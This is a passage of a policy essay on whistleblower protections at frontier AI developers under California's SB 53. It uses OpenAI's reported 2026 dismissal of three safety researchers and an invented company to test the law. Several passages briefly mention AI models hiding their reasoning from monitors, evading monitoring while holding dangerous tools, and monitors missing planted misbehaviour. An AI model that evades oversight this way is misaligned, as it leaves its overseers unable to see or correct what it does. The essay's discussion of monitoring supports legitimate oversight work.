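Asking staff whether they understand the policy would mostly measure their confidence. A better method, again an inference, is to give them short cases and see whether they choose the right course. Three questions might be:

- You expect a fault in the model to injure about ten people. Does SB 53 protect your warning, and does our policy?
- A recruiter sees an email about a skipped safety review. Whom can she tell?
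- You told your manager about a dangerous result a week ago, and the release is in eight days. What can you do now?

The survey should then ask people whether they would use the channel, and what would stop them. Suppose that 196 of Larkfield's 200 covered employees acknowledge the yearly notice, 110 answer the cases correctly and 70 say they would report through the channel. If Larkfield counted only acknowledgements, it could claim a 98% success rate, although just 35% of covered employees say they would use the channel.

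Survey answers have to be anonymous, and leaving out names isn't enough to ensure that on a team of five. An outside body such as a university could run the survey and combine the answers from small teams before the company sees any results. The survey would also give signatories to the EU Code evidence of a healthy risk culture, since the Code lists this kind of survey as an example of such evidence.

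A large developer could test whether training works. It would have to give everyone the required notice, but it could randomly choose half its covered employees for an extra session based on cases, then question both groups a month later. If the session raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 70%, the company would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larkfield has just enough covered employees to do this. Colleagues would talk about the session, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The company should offer the session to the other half afterwards.

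The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, since small totals are hard to interpret. A company can test its reporting channel by submitting a harmless practice report and recording how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a run. A practice report before June 2026 might have shown OpenAI that its on-call staff needed clearer instructions on when to stop a test.

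## Confidentiality rules and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

A company can promise its staff that they may report any danger and also forbid them to discuss its work with outsiders. These rules conflict when someone wants to take a warning outside the company. Workers unsure which rule their employer will enforce can learn more from what happened to their colleagues than from a notice. OpenAI's staff have had several such cases since 2024.

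### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future.

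After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released former staff from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

The agreement applied to departing staff, but it could also influence those who stayed. A researcher who saw a danger during training knew that if her managers ignored her and she resigned, speaking publicly might cost her most of her savings. A ban on retaliation in the staff handbook would have done little to reassure her.

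### Contracts and policies that block reports

California's SB 53 now limits such agreements. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban on enforcement means a company can't use a contract signed in 2024 to block a protected report in 2026. The section also forbids new contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations of law under section 1102.5.

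SB 53 would not have outlawed all of OpenAI's exit agreement, because it protects reports only to particular recipients, not to the public. SB 53 itself would still let a company ask a departing researcher not to criticise it in a newspaper, but the company couldn't stop her from calling the Attorney General while she was still an employee. It is unclear whether she keeps that right after her last day.

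An ordinary confidentiality rule can also violate the section. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, tells its testers never to show test results to anyone outside the company. Read literally, this rule stops a tester from taking a dangerous result to the Attorney General, so Larkfield needs to add an exception and should put it next to the rule. A tester who signed a strict contract on her first day may never find an exception on page 11 of a separate whistleblowing policy.

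The table shows whom a covered employee in California can tell. It assumes that she has good grounds for her report.

| Recipient | Catastrophic danger, under SB 53 | Violation of law, under § 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| A federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| Another state agency | Not protected | Protected |
| A manager with authority over her | Protected | Protected |
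| A covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Protected | Protected |
| A company lawyer or HR officer who can investigate, but is not a covered employee | Not protected, unless that person has authority over her | Protected |
| A colleague with no such authority | Not protected | Not protected |
| An outside safety organisation | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

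The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to it. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect an employee who warns that office about a danger. To be protected, she would also have to report a violation and rely on section 1102.5.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. New York's Attorney General also called for reports in 2026, which gives staff another external route. But the call does not itself protect anyone who answers it, so an employee in New York would depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

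### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on preserving the ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Wang was a co-author. The fullest account of the dismissals is the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation.

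In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

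Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter that summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

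On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

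About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, but they may have happened slightly earlier. The Wall Street Journal published its first report that day and, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, wrote that OpenAI had "recently" told employees about the dismissals. The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

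### The researchers' account and OpenAI's

The table lists each side's main claims, as reported by Hindustan Times and by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had spoken out about safety or worked with outside researchers, and the stated reasons were pretexts | They broke policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
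| Confidential information | All three deny sharing any outside the company | They mishandled it, but the company has not said publicly what it was |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as its reason, although she had asked to lose the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
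| Explanation given | Nothing in writing | The company generally keeps employment matters private |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that they had coordinated their communication with outsiders with board members and top executives, and that they had not been the source for The Information.

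In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI described a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. The company said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it agreed with their letter about keeping models monitorable.

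The lack of detail weakens OpenAI's account. The company has said publicly that the policies were clear, but not which ones the researchers broke or how. Its comment about the email access also leaves Wang's dismissal without a specific public explanation. But an employer may have good reasons not to publish an investigation's findings. Describing the information could reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, and naming an employee's misconduct could expose the company to a lawsuit.

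OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that the company dismissed him merely for disagreeing, though a company may tolerate criticism for months and then lose patience. OpenAI's agreement with the letter is weaker evidence because, as thezvi points out, the company would have endorsed those recommendations whether or not it supported them.

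Nobody has publicly shown what information the three mishandled, whether any of them was the source of the leak, or whether their safety concerns influenced the decision. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The deleted messages don't support either side's account, because they could have contained company secrets or something harmless.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

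According to the same letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the executives heard the warning early, and a ban on retaliation would not have changed their answer.

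### Whether SB 53 could protect them

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He was writing before the researchers had given their account, and declined to take a firm view of the dismissals.

The text of SB 53 supports his reading. METR and Redwood are not government authorities, and their staff are not OpenAI employees, even when OpenAI invites them in to investigate. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely because of how he communicated with METR, section 1107.1 would probably not protect him, even though talking to METR was part of his job.

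Bullock's point does not settle whether SB 53 protects the concerns that the researchers raised inside OpenAI. A researcher relying on those concerns would have to show, among other things, that she was a covered employee and that she told someone on the statutory list. Coverage seems likely for someone in a safety role, provided she worked in California. A senior executive with authority over her would be on the list, but it is less clear that a single board member would be. Posting in a channel with two dozen colleagues would count only if one of them was on the list.

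The requirement on the warning's content would be harder to meet, because the warning would have to concern a catastrophic danger. A proposal that the whole industry avoid a certain design looks more like policy advice than a report of danger. A warning that a particular model was evading its monitoring while it had access to dangerous tools would come much closer to meeting the requirement. The published accounts describe the concerns only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which kind of warning the researchers gave.

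Alternatively, a researcher could have reported a violation. If OpenAI had stopped monitoring its models in a way it had promised in its safety framework, both sections of the Labor Code could cover a report about it. None of the three has publicly identified such a broken promise.

### The contributing factor test

An employee who made a protected report must still show a link between the report and her dismissal. SB 53's test for that link comes from section 1102.6, which governs claims under section 1102.5. Kruger (2022) explained the test for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*

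Wallen Lawson sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the shop would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop. The supervisor continued to oversee Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson for poor performance.

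A federal trial court ruled against Lawson because he couldn't show that PPG had used poor performance as a pretext for dismissing him. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test, but did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. Under section 1102.6, a report only has to be a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, so an employee can win even if the company also had legitimate reasons. Once the employee shows this, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

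Clear and convincing evidence must show that something is highly probable, not just more likely than not. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that an engineer's warning contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for breaking a confidentiality rule. A 60% chance is enough to meet the engineer's burden but not the company's, so she wins. Under the test the trial court applied to Lawson, she could easily have lost, because the company really did care about the broken rule.

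The test could therefore help someone who broke a rule and also made a protected report. In a case like the researchers', a court would look at how OpenAI had treated any colleagues who used Signal with outsiders but never raised concerns. If those colleagues had kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed the three anyway. If it had dismissed them too, its defence would be much stronger. Investigation records and internal messages from before the dismissals would also matter, and a lawsuit could force the company to produce them.

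An employee seeking a temporary order while her case continues needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated section 1107.1. When deciding whether the order is fair, the court must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order can't stop the company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. An employee who suffers retaliation for a report under section 1102.5 can also sue for damages.

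### An executive's dismissal

Another dispute at OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn about an employer's motive. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, she had warned before the feature's release that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

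KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

The order of events fits her account, but people who oppose a product can also commit misconduct, and an employer can't ignore a discrimination complaint because the accused has criticised a launch. A real complaint may also have given managers a convenient reason to remove a critic. The contributing factor test was written for this kind of mixed motive, but it would apply only if she had made a protected report. SB 53 would probably not cover her warnings, since harm to users of an erotic chatbot is far from its definition of a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 could apply if she had reasonable cause to believe that the weak safeguards broke a law.

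### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, he believes he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

The public evidence on these cases doesn't show whether OpenAI uses its secrecy rules to get rid of critics or enforces them strictly against everyone. An employee who believed either would hesitate to talk to an outside evaluator. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and thezvi notes that current staff had not commented. They might have kept quiet because they were afraid or because they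 agreed with the company.

To limit the damage, a company can give a dismissed employee its reasons in writing and let her share them. Colleagues would then know which conduct to avoid. Otherwise, they may avoid everything she was known for, including legitimate safety work.

### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI had been giving such organisations more access at the time. Hindustan Times reports that it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

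Developers have a strong case for some secrecy. A new model design can be very valuable to a competitor, and a company can't make it secret again after a leak. Safety researchers also move between organisations. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, did contract work for METR and then joined METR within a few months. Even if everyone is honest, each move makes it harder to keep track of who knows what.

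In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This makes the limits clear to employees. But the dispute at OpenAI was about whether new architectures would hide a model's reasoning, and the rule might forbid an Anthropic employee with the same worry to explain it fully to METR.

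An employee could often describe the effect of a design change without revealing the design itself. Suppose a tester at Larkfield tells an evaluator that a new model writes out a third as many reasoning steps as the last one, and that the company's monitor now misses twice as much planted misbehaviour. The evaluator would know there was a problem and could ask to run its own tests. A competitor who obtained the same two figures would learn little about how to build the model.

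A workable rule might let staff share test results and observed behaviour freely, require approval for sharing design details, and name someone who must decide doubtful cases within a day or two. It should also state that none of these limits apply to protected reports to the authorities. Even if the named person refuses permission, the employee can still report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General and include design details in the report.

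The rule should specify a messaging system too. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could clear an employee of leaking. An approved, encrypted channel that keeps a log would give investigators better evidence than a personal phone. Some employees would speak less frankly if they knew their employer could read the log, so the company should restrict access and state when it may read the messages.

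Detailed rules also give a company more grounds for dismissing people, and a manager who dislikes a critic can search the log for a technical breach. A vague rule is worse for the critic, because the company decides afterwards what it meant. Clear rules also help a developer that has to prove in court that it would have dismissed an employee regardless of her safety report. Its best evidence is a written rule she knew about and a record of enforcing it against people who had never complained.
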